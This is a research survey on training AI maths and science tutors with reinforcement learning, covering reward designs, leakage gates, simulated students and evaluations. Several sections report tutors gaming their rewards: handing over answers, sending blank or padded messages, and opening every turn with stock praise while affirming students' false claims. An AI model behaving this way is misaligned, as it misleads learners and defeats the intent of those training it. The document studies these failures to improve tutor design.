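A response that scores below zero for format, factual accuracy or safety receives −15 in place of its total. This *veto* works like the hard reward in the maths experiments but penalises different faults. It applied to 8–12 percent of responses early in training and to fewer than 2 percent later. When He and colleagues trained the tutor without the veto, its rating for professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10 on one set of cases, while its rating for teaching strategy hardly changed.

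Revealing the diagnosis doesn't trigger the veto. A tutor that states a correct diagnosis safely and in the right format loses points only for failing to ask an open question. The safeguard against giving away the diagnosis therefore comes from that criterion and from no longer rewarding the final diagnosis. Removing the axis for instructions and structure lowered the teaching-strategy rating from 8.33 to 7.95, but He and colleagues did not count how often the tutor then gave the diagnosis away.

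Another of their tests has the same gap. They gave one simulated student in each group a mistaken belief, and the tutor got the student to correct it in 88.5 percent of trials. A trial counted as a success if the student admitted the error and revised the statement in the next turn, but a student might also do that after being told the correction.

Dinucu-Jianu et al. compared tutors with the same starting model, student and problems, so their results are good evidence that an outcome-only reward can cause a large increase in telling and that a penalty can prevent most of it. The support from He et al. is much weaker because, although they add a second subject and a group of students, they report only an informal observation.

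Both teams trained their tutors with simulated students. He and colleagues then had 200 medical students try the finished tutor. The students rated the experience 8.61 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.42 for OpenAI's o3, but took no test afterwards. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had no human students, and their same-problem test could not show whether a student had learned the method or copied the answer.

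## Testing the student on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina and colleagues changed the test so that copying the tutor's answer would not help the student. After the dialogue, the simulated student gets a new problem of the same kind and can no longer see anything the tutor wrote. They call this a *masked near-transfer post-test* and the training method built on it EDUARDO. They used it to train four tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. The student was the same small Llama model as in the 2025 experiments.

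### From pre-test to gain

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the new problems by rewriting 10,000 maths problems with different numbers or a different story, keeping the structure of the solution. It then solved each variant in a fresh session without seeing the intended answer, and Macina and colleagues kept the variant only if the two answers matched. For example, one original problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. Its variant uses 34,034 instead, and the answer is 50.

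The student attempted every original problem and every variant 16 times without help. Macina and colleagues removed variants that the student solved more than 75 percent of the time, and those that were much easier or harder than the original. This left 8,671 pairs. In the training set, the student solved 28.9 percent of the originals and 28.0 percent of the variants on average, although individual pairs matched less closely.

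The student first attempts a variant of the original problem 16 times without help, as a pre-test. The tutor and student then discuss the original problem, with at most 11 messages from the tutor and 10 from the student. When they finish, the program replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages in place. The student attempts the variant another 16 times with this transcript in its input, as a post-test.

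For the jacket, the variant might be a $120 bicycle with 25 percent off and then another 10 percent off the reduced price, which comes to $81. If the tutor stated the jacket's price, the student's own messages contain little besides "36", which doesn't help with the new problem. A student who worked through the steps has written that the first discount leaves $40 and that the second comes off the $40, and can apply the same steps to the $120 bicycle.

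The reward starts from the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the student makes, which Cordillera's designers also used. If the solve rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the gain is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. If the rate falls, the program uses the plain difference, so a drop from 0.3 to 0.2 counts as −0.1. The division is meant to make progress on hard and easy problems count equally, but it also favours students who start high. A rise from 0.7 to 0.8 counts as about 0.33, more than the rise from 0.3 to 0.5.

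### Two gates in place of a weighted penalty

A dialogue receives its gain as a reward only if it passes two gates. One enforces the no-handover rule. The other rejects a dialogue if the tutor says something false, confirms a wrong step, "corrects" a right one or leaves a student's mistake standing at the end. It also rejects dictated speech, garbled output and dialogues in which the tutor never tries to teach. Each gate is decided by a majority of three votes from a language model. A dialogue that fails either gate receives −0.2, however well the student did.

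The tutor is banned from dictating what the student says because masking hides only the tutor's messages, so anything the student repeats stays visible. During development, Macina and colleagues also saw tutors write messages with no content and get rewarded for progress the student made alone.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues needed a penalty large enough to outweigh the higher solve rate that telling the student the answer produced on the same problem. Macina and colleagues argue that their gates need no such balancing because telling no longer raises the gain, and they set the reward for failing a gate at −0.2 for all four tutors. The value still has some effect, because a tutor that passes both gates but confuses the student, lowering the solve rate from 0.5 to 0.2, earns −0.3 and does worse than a tutor that failed a gate.

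The majority vote is also more lenient than the 2025 rule, under which one rejection was enough to reject a dialogue. Suppose each verdict has a 60 percent chance of catching a handover and a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good dialogue. If the errors were independent, a majority of three would catch about 65 percent of handovers, compared with at least 84 percent under the 2025 rule, but would wrongly reject fewer than 1 percent of good dialogues.

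### Results for the four tutors

Macina and colleagues tested each tutor on 494 problems held out of training and used a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check for handovers.

| Size | Gain on the new problem, before and after training | Dialogues with handover, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | +0.10, +0.25 | 17%, 31% |
| 9B | +0.22, +0.25 | 23%, 25% |
| 14B | +0.19, +0.21 | 98%, 32% |
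| 27B | +0.22, +0.29 | 9%, 9% |

The 14B tutor is the only clear case where training reduced telling, and the reduction was large. Handovers were so common at the start of training that, if they had been spread evenly across problems, about 72 percent of its groups of 16 dialogues would have contained nothing else. In those groups, the update would have had no guiding to reinforce.

The 27B tutor rarely handed over the solution, either before or after training. After training, the three smaller tutors still did so in 25 to 32 percent of dialogues, compared with 5 to 7 percent for two Gemini models that had no training as tutors. The pre-training figures for the 4B and 9B tutors are too low for a fair comparison, because many of their messages reached the student blank.

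### Removing one part at a time

Macina and colleagues then trained the 4B tutor three more times, leaving out a different part of the method each time. The last column shows how often MathTutorBench's scorer rated the tutor's reply above a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded lesson.

| Version | Gain on the new problem | Dialogues with handover | Preferred to the human teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
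| Full method | +0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | +0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Original problem as the test | +0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Tutor's words left visible | +0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The 13 percent looks like the best result in the column mostly because the tutor often sent blank messages, which can't give anything away. These tutors reason privately before each message, and the reasoning and the message share a limit of 4,192 tokens. In this version, the tutor used up the limit on reasoning in 27 percent of its turns and sent nothing. A separate limit on conversation length cut short 40 percent of the dialogues. The untrained 4B model sent blank messages in 70 percent of its turns, so its 17 percent is no more reliable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how hiding the tutor's words affects telling, or whether the 4B tutor told more or less often after training.

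Macina and colleagues credit the gates with controlling handover, but the new problem seems to matter too, since going back to the original one raised handover by 17 points with both gates still in place. This fits the argument about incentives, because a student who has written "36" in its own message can still read it when the tutor's messages are hidden, so telling the student the answer can again earn a reward on the original problem. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, at one size, and tested one saved copy of each tutor. The rise from 31 to 61 percent is probably too large to be due to chance in training, but the smaller differences could be.

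### Telling stops paying but costs nothing

The most important result is that the student gained almost as much without the gates (+0.23) as with them (+0.25), even though the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often without them. According to Macina and colleagues, the student levels off at about 0.24 whether it works out the answer or copies it.

Giving the student the answer therefore had little effect on the reward, so training did not discourage a tutor that already gave answers from doing so. In this method, only the gates penalize giving the answer.

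"Neutral" here means that the experiment couldn't detect a difference. If telling produced the same average gain in both versions, and guiding did too, the two handover rates and gains imply an average gain of about 0.20 for telling and 0.27 for guiding. But given the confidence intervals, the gain from telling could be anywhere from 0.24 lower than the gain from guiding to 0.11 higher. The reward also discounts gains when the tutor's private reasoning exceeds 512 tokens in a turn. This may have slightly favoured telling, because the tutor trained without gates averaged 398 tokens, compared with 544 for the one trained with them.

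The student's score also depended surprisingly little on the tutor. It rose by 0.19 with the untrained 14B tutor, which gave the solution away in 98 percent of dialogues, and by 0.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in 5 percent. Even with the untrained 4B tutor, which was silent most of the time, it rose by 0.10. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts, which stay in its notes for it to build on.

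Giving the answer might not be neutral when the student is a person. In the Turkish trial, practising with a chatbot that gave answers lowered pupils' exam scores. A reward based on that exam could penalize giving answers even without a gate. The simulated student can't lose anything by skipping practice, so the neutral result may reflect this student more than the effect of giving answers.

A different simulated student might also have produced a different tutor. In a small chess experiment by Yang and colleagues, a tutor trained with a student model built from real players' records was better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student.

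### Blocking the answer before the student sees it

*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method to discourage the tutor from giving away the answer. It keeps the original problem as the test and leaves the accepted part of the dialogue visible, but a language model checks each of the tutor's messages before the student sees it. If the message contains the final answer, or a calculation that works out to it, the message is withheld from the student and the tutor gets a complaint instead.

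Most of the simulated students also have a second filter that lets through only one style of teaching. For example, one filter lets through only explanations of why a step holds, and another only comparisons of two approaches. The tutor isn't told which filter its student has and must work it out from the student's complaints.

A blocked message uses up one of the tutor's ten turns and can't improve the student's score. Training also counts its reward as zero, then subtracts the average reward for the same turn in other dialogues on the problem. If that average is 0.2, the blocked message gets −0.2 before scaling. Training therefore discourages the tutor from stating the answer, even though the reward contains no explicit penalty for it.

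With the trained tutor, students solved 69.0 percent of the problems on average, compared with 48.6 percent with the untrained one and 36 percent alone. Three training runs averaged 68.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The tutor also helped student models that weren't used in its training. With the Llama model that Macina and colleagues used, the share of problems solved rose from 37.5 to 53.5 percent. The repeated runs and the tests with new students make this evidence firmer than the 4B comparison.

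Xu and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for every blocked message. The tutor's average teaching score on MathTutorBench fell from 79.2 to 70.6 percent with a penalty of 0.25, and to 66.0 percent with 0.5. They conclude that penalties based on predefined criteria make a tutor generalise worse.

That seems to contradict Macina and colleagues, whose tutor told students the answer far more often without a penalty. But in Xu and colleagues' system, blocked messages already put the tutor at a disadvantage before the penalty was added, and the penalty applied to both filters. A tutor facing an unfamiliar student has to try a teaching style to see whether it works, and a penalty for guessing wrong probably discourages trying. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of penalising stated answers.

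The filter against answers is also much narrower than the no-handover rule. It would block "40 − 4" for the jacket, but it wouldn't block a tutor from working out the $40 and telling the student to take 10 percent off it, even though that tutor would have made every decision in the problem. Xu and colleagues don't report how often their tutor did this.

For students with no preferred style, about 83 percent of the tutor's messages got through the filter both before and after training. Some of the blocked messages were probably harmless, since the filter checks only whether a message contains the answer. It would block a tutor for confirming an answer the student had already found.

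### How the tutor's behaviour changed

To see how EDUARDO changed the 27B tutor, Macina and colleagues ran the tutor on 100 dialogues from TutorMoments before and after training. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort its turns into 13 kinds of move.

| Move | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Request for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 18.5% | 3.9% |
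| Supplied answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirmation | 1.7% | 2.0% |

In one dialogue, the student has to decide which of two number sequences is arithmetic. Katie adds 2 each time and Tom doubles. The untrained model explains that Katie's is arithmetic because it keeps adding 2, and tells the student which box to tick. The student replies, "Okay." The trained tutor asks for the key difference between the sequences, and the student gives the explanation.

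The gates account for most of the fall in explanations and supplied answers, but they don't require the tutor to ask for reasons. Macina and colleagues suggest that the tutor learned to ask because a student who answers "why?" writes down reasoning that it can reuse on the new problem. That is plausible, but the tutor was already instructed during training to leave the decisions to the student, and told that students remember best what they put into their own words. Macina and colleagues report these moves only for the full method, so it isn't clear which part of it produced the change.

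The instructions probably also explain why supplied answers fell so sharply here when the same tutor's handover rate stayed at 9 percent on the training problems. The instructions for the training problems prohibited handing over the solution, and the untrained 27B model already mostly complied. The plain TutorMoments prompt didn't state the benchmark's scoring criteria. When Macina and colleagues added those criteria, the untrained model's behaviour changed a great deal and the trained model's hardly changed, so training had made the tutor depend less on being told how to teach.

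### Independent work and the end of the episode

After training, the tutor completely stopped asking the student to work on something independently. Asking this is useful, and human tutors do it as part of *fading*, the gradual withdrawal of help as a learner improves.

The trained tutor had nothing to gain from fading its help, because working alone benefits the student mainly on later problems and each episode covers only one. The program also gives the student a problem to solve alone at the end, whatever the tutor does. Setting independent work may even have been risky, because a dialogue that ends with an uncorrected mistake fails the correctness gate.

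An outcome-only reward can favour only behaviour whose benefits appear before the program measures the outcome. Testing the student on a new problem gives the tutor a reason to teach the method, but the test comes immediately, with the student's notes still in view, so the tutor gets no credit for anything that helps only a week later. A later test would capture more of what teachers care about, but some benefits would always appear after it.

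Recorded lessons won't necessarily teach a tutor to fade its help either. *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026) notes that its tutoring data had no student identifiers, so it couldn't follow one learner from problem to problem. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead designed a tutor to give more support when the learner stalls and to withdraw that support when the learner uses it. This tutor doesn't need a reward that spans several problems, but its designers have to know in advance when help should increase or fade.

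The no-handover gate has the same weakness, because its judge reads one dialogue at a time. A tutor could give away the first half of a solution on Monday and the second half on Tuesday, and pass both times. Muttineni, David and Narayan (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, propose a ledger that records how much of each solution the tutor has disclosed across sessions. Educators set the limit on disclosure, and steps the learner has demonstrated count in the learner's favour. The ledger has so far been tested only with scripted learners.

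The obvious remedy is to train the tutor on episodes of ten problems, but each reward would then require a much longer dialogue, and a single score would have to cover many more turns. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by optimising the order of the practice problems rather than the conversation. Their program estimates how much a student has mastered, how fast the student learns and what level the student could reach. It then simulates many sequences of easier and harder problems, picks the one with the best predicted result, and gives the student the first problem in it. After each problem, it updates the estimates and plans again.

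A trial tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which was instructed to avoid giving answers before a student had made a substantial effort. Half got problems chosen by the program, and half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those whose problems were chosen by the program scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final written exam taken without AI. The trial shows that planning over many problems can help real students, but not how to train a chatbot to gradually reduce its help.

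### Rewarding what learners can do alone

In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built the learner's later independence into the reward for a drone-racing coach. The coach shares the controls with the learner and decides from moment to moment how much to steer. Ideally, its reward would be how well the learner would fly from that point on if the coach stopped helping.

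Calculating that at every moment would take a lot of computation, so Wang and colleagues rewarded each change in a simulated learner's skill. These changes add up to the total improvement over a practice session. Unlike the frozen language model, this learner can get better or worse. Wang and colleagues chose to make successes help beginners most and to have skilled learners get more out of their failures, so a coach that helps beginners more and lets skilled pilots crash may be learning their assumptions about how practice works.

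They then tested the coach on 33 people in three groups of 11. After about 40 minutes of practice, lap times had fallen by 27.9 percent with the coach, 11.3 percent with help that faded on a fixed schedule, and 6.2 percent with a copilot that intervened only as needed to keep the flight safe and successful. The direct comparisons between groups weren't statistically significant, with p-values from 0.09 to 0.16, so the coach's advantage is promising but not established. The test came at the end of the session, so it doesn't show how much the pilots retained.

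*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) also deals with shared control. It estimates how well a person would do from a given situation with and without help, and uses the comparison to find challenges at the edge of the person's ability. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) adds a memory term to the reward, so a tutor earns credit both for teaching something new and for making an old memory fade more slowly, measured as an increase in its half-life. The tutor can then be rewarded for review immediately, without a test months later, but the reward is only as accurate as the model of forgetting.

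The most direct solution is to test people, as Cordillera's designers did. Later systems used the same kind of reward. The tutor in *HOPE* (2023) was rewarded only after its students took a 20-problem post-test. Fourteen of those problems had the same structure as the pre-test problems, and six did not. Results with people have been mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023) found no significant difference in overall improvement between the tutor and control conditions, although students who started with low scores gained more.

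Differences on transfer tests can also be hard to detect in human students. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the UK trial of LearnLM, help from a human tutor raised success on the first question of the next unit by an estimated 4.6 percentage points over fixed hints, but the interval (−0.7 to 9.7) included zero. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on language-model tutors and found especially little evidence on transfer and delayed retention.

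Collecting enough human results to train a tutor takes years. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024) describes a policy trained on the learning gains of 2,716 students from 13 semesters of classes. A typical EDUARDO run simulates about 25,600 dialogues in 10 to 12 hours.

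## Rewarding how the tutor teaches, and how those rewards are gamed in turn

Testing a student on a new problem is slow, and testing weeks later is slower. The transcript is available as soon as the dialogue ends, so a designer can have a judge score the teaching in it instead. Under this process reward, telling the student the answer has no automatic advantage, because the tutor earns nothing extra when the student copies it. A designer can also set *constraints*, limits that the tutor should respect even when breaking them would earn more reward. Both approaches require someone to describe good teaching, and a tutor may fit the description without teaching well.

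### Eight scores for each dialogue

Chang and colleagues built a detailed process reward for their system, PEARL. A judge scores the tutor by reading the finished dialogue, without testing the student. The eight scores cover accuracy, avoiding leakage, completeness, managing the student's mental load, Socratic guidance, prompting the student to reflect (*metacognition*), adapting to the student, and emotional support. If the tutoring is incomplete, for example because it stopped before the student reached the right answer, all eight scores become zero.

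The leakage rule covers only premature telling. The tutor may explain directly once the student has made enough attempts, stays stuck or explicitly asks for an explanation. This is looser than the no-handover rule, under which the tutor may never state the answer before the student does.

The PEARL judge is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 803,000 dialogue annotations by Gemini 3 Pro. When two experienced teachers compared 300 pairs of dialogues, the judge agreed with them on 82 percent. MathTutorBench's scorer, built to rate single replies, agreed with them on 51 percent, about the same as guessing. The PEARL judge agreed with the teachers on 94 percent of pairs that differed clearly in quality, but only 69 percent of close ones. Group-relative training often has to rank close dialogues, because the same tutor produces them all on the same problem.

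PEARL's simulated student has an explicit record of what it knows. A language model lists the knowledge a problem requires, and fixed rules mark which items depend on others. For the jacket problem, the student would need to know how to take a percentage of an amount before it could apply one discount after another. The record changes during the conversation, so this student can learn in a limited sense. The student also has five traits, such as perseverance and attention. For each reply, the program first picks an intention, such as attempting a step or asking for help, and then writes a message to match.

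This simulated student showed frustration or disengagement in 2.9 percent of its turns, while two older simulators never did. But it was only slightly harder to tell from a real student. When human experts saw a real student's reply next to a simulated one, they picked out the real one 62 percent of the time, compared with 63 and 65 percent for the older simulators.

### Combining the scores

The simplest way to use eight scores is to average them and compare the averages within a group of dialogues. The trouble is that a quality on which the dialogues differ a lot then drowns out one on which they differ a little. Suppose a tutor holds four dialogues about the jacket, and the judge scores two qualities:

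| Dialogue | Guidance | Avoiding leakage | Advantage from the average | Advantage from separate comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good questions, some leakage | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.70 | −0.37 |
| Good questions, less leakage | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.26 | +0.79 |
| Poor questions (two dialogues) | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.98 | −0.21 |

With averaged scores, training reinforces the dialogue that leaked most, because its good questions outweigh the leak. Chang and colleagues instead compute an advantage for each quality separately and then average the advantages, so the leak counts fully. Comparing each quality separately can also magnify trivial differences, which is one reason to round the scores to five levels first.

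Their experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. They added the parts of the method one at a time, and their own judge scored the results out of 100:

| Version | Avoiding leakage | Guidance | Metacognition | Rounds per dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 74.1 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 16.7 |
| Separate comparisons added | 84.7 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 16.4 |
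| Rounding added | 84.7 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 15.0 |
| Turn penalty added | 89.3 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the tutor slightly worse at avoiding leakage, even though this was one of the eight qualities. The tutor improved at it only when the scores were compared separately.

The same step more than doubled the length of the dialogues. A longer dialogue gives the tutor more chances to show each quality, and the reward didn't yet discourage length. When the turn penalty brought the dialogues back to about seven rounds, the metacognition score didn't fall, so much of the extra conversation was probably padding.

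Other judges confirm that the tutor improved, but they rank it below GPT-5.1. The training judge gave the tutor an average score of 92.9 and GPT-5.1 an average of 91.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the tutor 84.2 and GPT-5.1 85.7. In blind comparisons of dialogues, teachers also preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor, by 52 percent to 38 percent with the rest tied, but they clearly preferred the trained tutor to its starting model. A small bias in the tutor towards what the training judge scores highly would explain this pattern.

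The teachers preferred GPT-5.1 even though the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave it only 51.6 for avoiding leakage and gave the trained tutor 76.5. Either the teachers penalized leakage less than the judge did, or they thought other qualities made up for it. Only a test of what students learned could show whether the teachers or the judge was right, and Chang and colleagues leave that for future work.

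### Does a penalty for telling backfire?

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a science tutor for children aged 8 to 12 and got their best result after removing the penalty for telling. Their reward for each reply is:

R = α × cognitive depth + β × engagement − γ × directness

*Cognitive depth* uses Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of mental demand from remembering (1) to creating (6). A language model places the child's message and the tutor's reply on the scale, and the reward is the difference divided by 5. If a child asks a level 1 question and the tutor replies at level 4, the score is 0.6. *Engagement* depends on surface features, such as analogies, rhetorical questions and talk of extremes, that tended to precede further questions from children on a real platform. *Directness* is the share of terms on a list of key terms that the tutor uses before the child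 does. If the list for a question about plants has four terms and the tutor introduces only "photosynthesis", directness is 0.25.

The tutor then discussed 30 new questions with a simulated child, for up to four rounds each. A dialogue succeeded if the child stated the target concept and the tutor had used none of the key terms.

| Training | Successes out of 30 | Dialogues with a key term |
| --- | --- | --- |
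| Fine-tuning on examples | 15 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning, γ = 0.2 | 13 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning, γ = 0 | 19 | 4 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary in general, including words the tutor could have used as cues, and so worked against the engagement reward. That could explain why fewer children reached the concept, but not why the penalized tutor used the forbidden words *more* often.

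Chance is a simpler explanation. Leakage differs by only three dialogues, and six more successes out of 30 isn't strong evidence either. Wang and colleagues also tried nine other sets of weights and rated each by its success rate minus half its leakage rate. Every trial with γ of at least 0.2 and β of at most 0.4 scored below zero, but their main run, with γ = 0.2 and β = 0.4, scored 0.32. Unless α has a very large effect, results from this training vary too much for one run at each setting to show what the penalty does.

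Even if the result is right, it doesn't contradict the case for a leakage penalty in the maths experiments, where the reward was the student's solve rate. Here, neither positive term measures success. A reply that names photosynthesis and explains it will probably score lower for depth than one that asks what would happen to a plant in the dark. Giving the answer was therefore already a poor strategy at γ = 0, much as it was under Xu and colleagues' filter, where adding a penalty also made the tutor worse.

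The penalty was also small. With α = 0.4, moving a reply up one Bloom level adds 0.08 to the reward, while introducing one of four key terms subtracts 0.05. And a tutor could easily evade the word list by explaining how leaves use sunlight to make sugar, which gives away the concept without using the word "photosynthesis".

### Scoring the next reply, or the tutor's private reasoning

Some methods reward each turn by its likely effect on the student. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) uses *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. A rubric for good teaching and a model's prediction of whether the student will respond correctly determine which reply is better. The trained tutor had the highest predicted student correctness of any method compared and nearly matched GPT-4o on the rubric.

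This reward arrives at once and is tied to a single reply, but the tutor can raise it by asking an easy question. A student is much more likely to answer "What is 20 percent of 50?" correctly than "Why did you add the two discounts?", so the prediction gives the first question a higher score, and only the rubric can score the second higher. *UCO* (2025) similarly criticises rewards for correct student steps, because the tutor earns them whether or not the student understands the steps. It proposes rewarding changes in the student's estimated understanding and help that fits what the student can nearly do alone.

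Lee, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding How Models Think Pedagogically*, also scored the private reasoning a tutor writes before it replies. They kept a reward for the solve rate and a penalty for poor teaching, and added up to 0.12 or subtracted up to 0.18 depending on how well the reasoning considered the student. With an ordinary prompt, the reward for reasoning left leakage unchanged at 18 percent of replies. With a prompt based on George Pólya's four steps for solving problems, leakage was higher, at 21.4 percent, and the reward cut it to 17.2 percent. The reward therefore mostly undid the increase that came with the new prompt.

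### A tutor that learned to sound attentive

In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) tried rewarding good teaching without measuring the student's success. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with group-relative policy optimisation, using a larger Qwen model to score each conversation. It gave one point for each of five qualities: managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition, stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. Google's LearnLM team had used these qualities to evaluate tutors, so they were a reasonable choice.

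The tutor ended up opening almost every turn with a stock phrase such as "That's great to hear! You mentioned that you're...", repeating what the student had said and asking another question. In one conversation, a student claims that Pythagoras' theorem gives the perimeter of any triangle when two sides are known. The tutor calls this a great insight, repeats it, and asks whether the theorem applies to right triangles. The student guesses that it works for most triangles but perhaps best for those with a right angle. The tutor calls that a great insight too, repeats it, and asks how it helps with the sides of a right triangle. The tutor never tells the student that the first claim was wrong or what the theorem says.

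Such turns could earn points because repeating a student's words looks like adapting to the learner, and asking a question looks like active learning, whatever the subject. A formula that works in every conversation is also safer than a specific question, which may confuse the student or miss the point. Tio and colleagues base their account on an informal reading of transcripts from one small experiment, so it shows that this collapse can happen but not how often. Their main system uses reinforcement learning only to choose the next topic and does not train the language model that talks to the student.

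A better judge wouldn't necessarily have helped. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a judge's mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. In its experiments, strong judges preferred a trained model's answers to the original model's when scoring with the rubric, but preferred the original's when judging overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded covering every point and penalized wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance too little. The five teaching qualities have a similar gap, since they don't include accuracy or penalize saying the same thing every turn.

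### Agreeing with the student's mistakes

Tio and colleagues call one result of this gap an *agreeable inaccuracy*, in which the tutor affirms a student's false statement or leaves it uncorrected. In their example, a student confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit and says that ice freezes at 32°C, and the tutor praises the insight. They blame rewards that favour encouraging phrases over plain corrections. Similarly, when He and colleagues rewarded friendliness in early runs of their clinical tutor, it sometimes softened or avoided a correction after a student had drawn a dangerous conclusion about a patient.

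A tutor can give a student too much information by supplying the answer, or too little by agreeing with a wrong one. Either way, the student can leave the conversation without having corrected their own reasoning.

Tio and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search conversations from six models to find out how common agreeable inaccuracies are. TutorRL is the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained, and SocraticLM is an earlier model built for Socratic teaching.

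| Model | Errors found | Words examined | Errors per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutor trained on the five qualities | 40 | 148,063 | 0.27 |
| TutorRL with private planning | 27 | 77,755 | 0.35 |
| TutorRL | 9 | 22,880 | 0.39 |
| SocraticLM | 83 | 134,749 | 0.62 |
| Llama, untrained | 1 | 804 | 1.24 |
| Qwen, untrained | 1 | 679 | 1.47 |

The tutor trained on the five qualities has the lowest error rate of the six, and the untrained models have the highest. But the untrained models make the fewest errors in total, and that tutor makes the second most. Neither ranking is reliable by itself, because the amounts of text differ by a factor of more than 200.

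Each untrained model's rate is based on a single error. If the untrained Qwen model made errors at the trained tutor's rate of 0.27 per 1,000 words, a 679-word sample would still contain at least one about one time in six. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 8 per 1,000 words, so the table is not good evidence that training made these errors more or less common. The comparison between SocraticLM and the trained tutor is much firmer, because their samples are similar in size and SocraticLM made twice as many errors.

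Counting errors per word also favours wordy tutors. Adding a stock opener to every turn lowers a tutor's error rate, because the tutor says more words without facing more student mistakes. It would be fairer to count how many of the student's false statements the tutor corrected. A tutor whose student made no mistakes would then get no credit for having affirmed none.

### A minimum amount of thinking

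Constraints are meant to prevent this kind of drift by limiting what the tutor may do to earn reward. Olukola and Rahimi tested their minimum for average mental demand over ten actions in a simulated Python course with 27 concepts. Instead of writing messages, their agent chooses among eight actions: encouragement, a hint, a simple explanation, a detailed explanation, an example, a knowledge check, an exercise and a challenge. None of these actions states the answer, so they studied a tutor that encourages too much rather than one that gives away answers.

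In the simulation, encouragement raises engagement more than any other action but teaches nothing. The researchers designed it this way to isolate the problem, and acknowledge that real encouragement can keep a struggling learner going. They compared agents rewarded for engagement, for *mastery* (the learner's estimated knowledge), and for a mixture of 30 percent engagement, 50 percent mastery and 20 percent suitable teaching choices. A fourth agent had the mixed reward and two constraints. It had to meet the minimum demand, and it could teach a concept only after the learner knew its prerequisites.

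The agent with the mixed reward chose encouragement 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 25.8 percent for the agent rewarded only for engagement. Giving mastery the largest weight didn't prevent this because mastery and engagement were on different scales. The program multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100, then applied weights of 0.3 and 0.5. Encouragement raised engagement by up to 0.8, which added up to 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward. A typical teaching step raised mastery by about 0.01, which added about 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.50. Teaching could also raise engagement, but encouragement was the more dependable source of reward.

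To compare the agents, Olukola and Rahimi propose a *Reward Hacking Severity Index*:

index = (reward earned / highest reward earned by any agent) × rule violations

The second factor is the root mean square of three violation rates: how often the agent fails to produce enough progress, falls below the minimum demand, or builds up engagement out of proportion to mastery. For the agent rewarded for engagement, the rates were 0.538, 0.708 and 0.677, which combine to 0.645. This agent earned the highest reward, so its index is 1.000 × 0.645 = 0.645. The constrained agent earned 43.3 percent as much and had a combined violation rate of 0.237, so its index is 0.433 × 0.237, or about 0.10.

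| Agent | Encouragement | Share of highest reward | Violations | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | 25.8% | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Mixed reward | 32.6% | 0.524 | 0.606 | 0.317 |
| Mastery | 1.9% | 0.319 | 0.328 | 0.105 |
| Mixed reward with constraints | 12.2% | 0.433 | 0.237 | 0.102 |

The constraints clearly improved on the mixed reward. But an unconstrained agent rewarded only for mastery did almost as well on the index, and its gains in mastery were within 0.001 of the constrained agent's for every type of learner. In this simulation, removing engagement from the reward worked about as well as constraining the agent. Designers outside a simulation usually can't do this because they can't measure mastery directly.

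The index is also hard to interpret. It multiplies violations by reward, so an agent that breaks many rules but earns little can look safe. The agents' rewards also measure different things, so the mastery agent's 0.319 compares total mastery points with total engagement points. The separate violation rates are more informative. The mastery agent, which relied heavily on explanations, fell below the minimum demand in 39.1 percent of ten-action windows. The constrained agent did so in 5.8 percent, although a program was enforcing the minimum for that agent.

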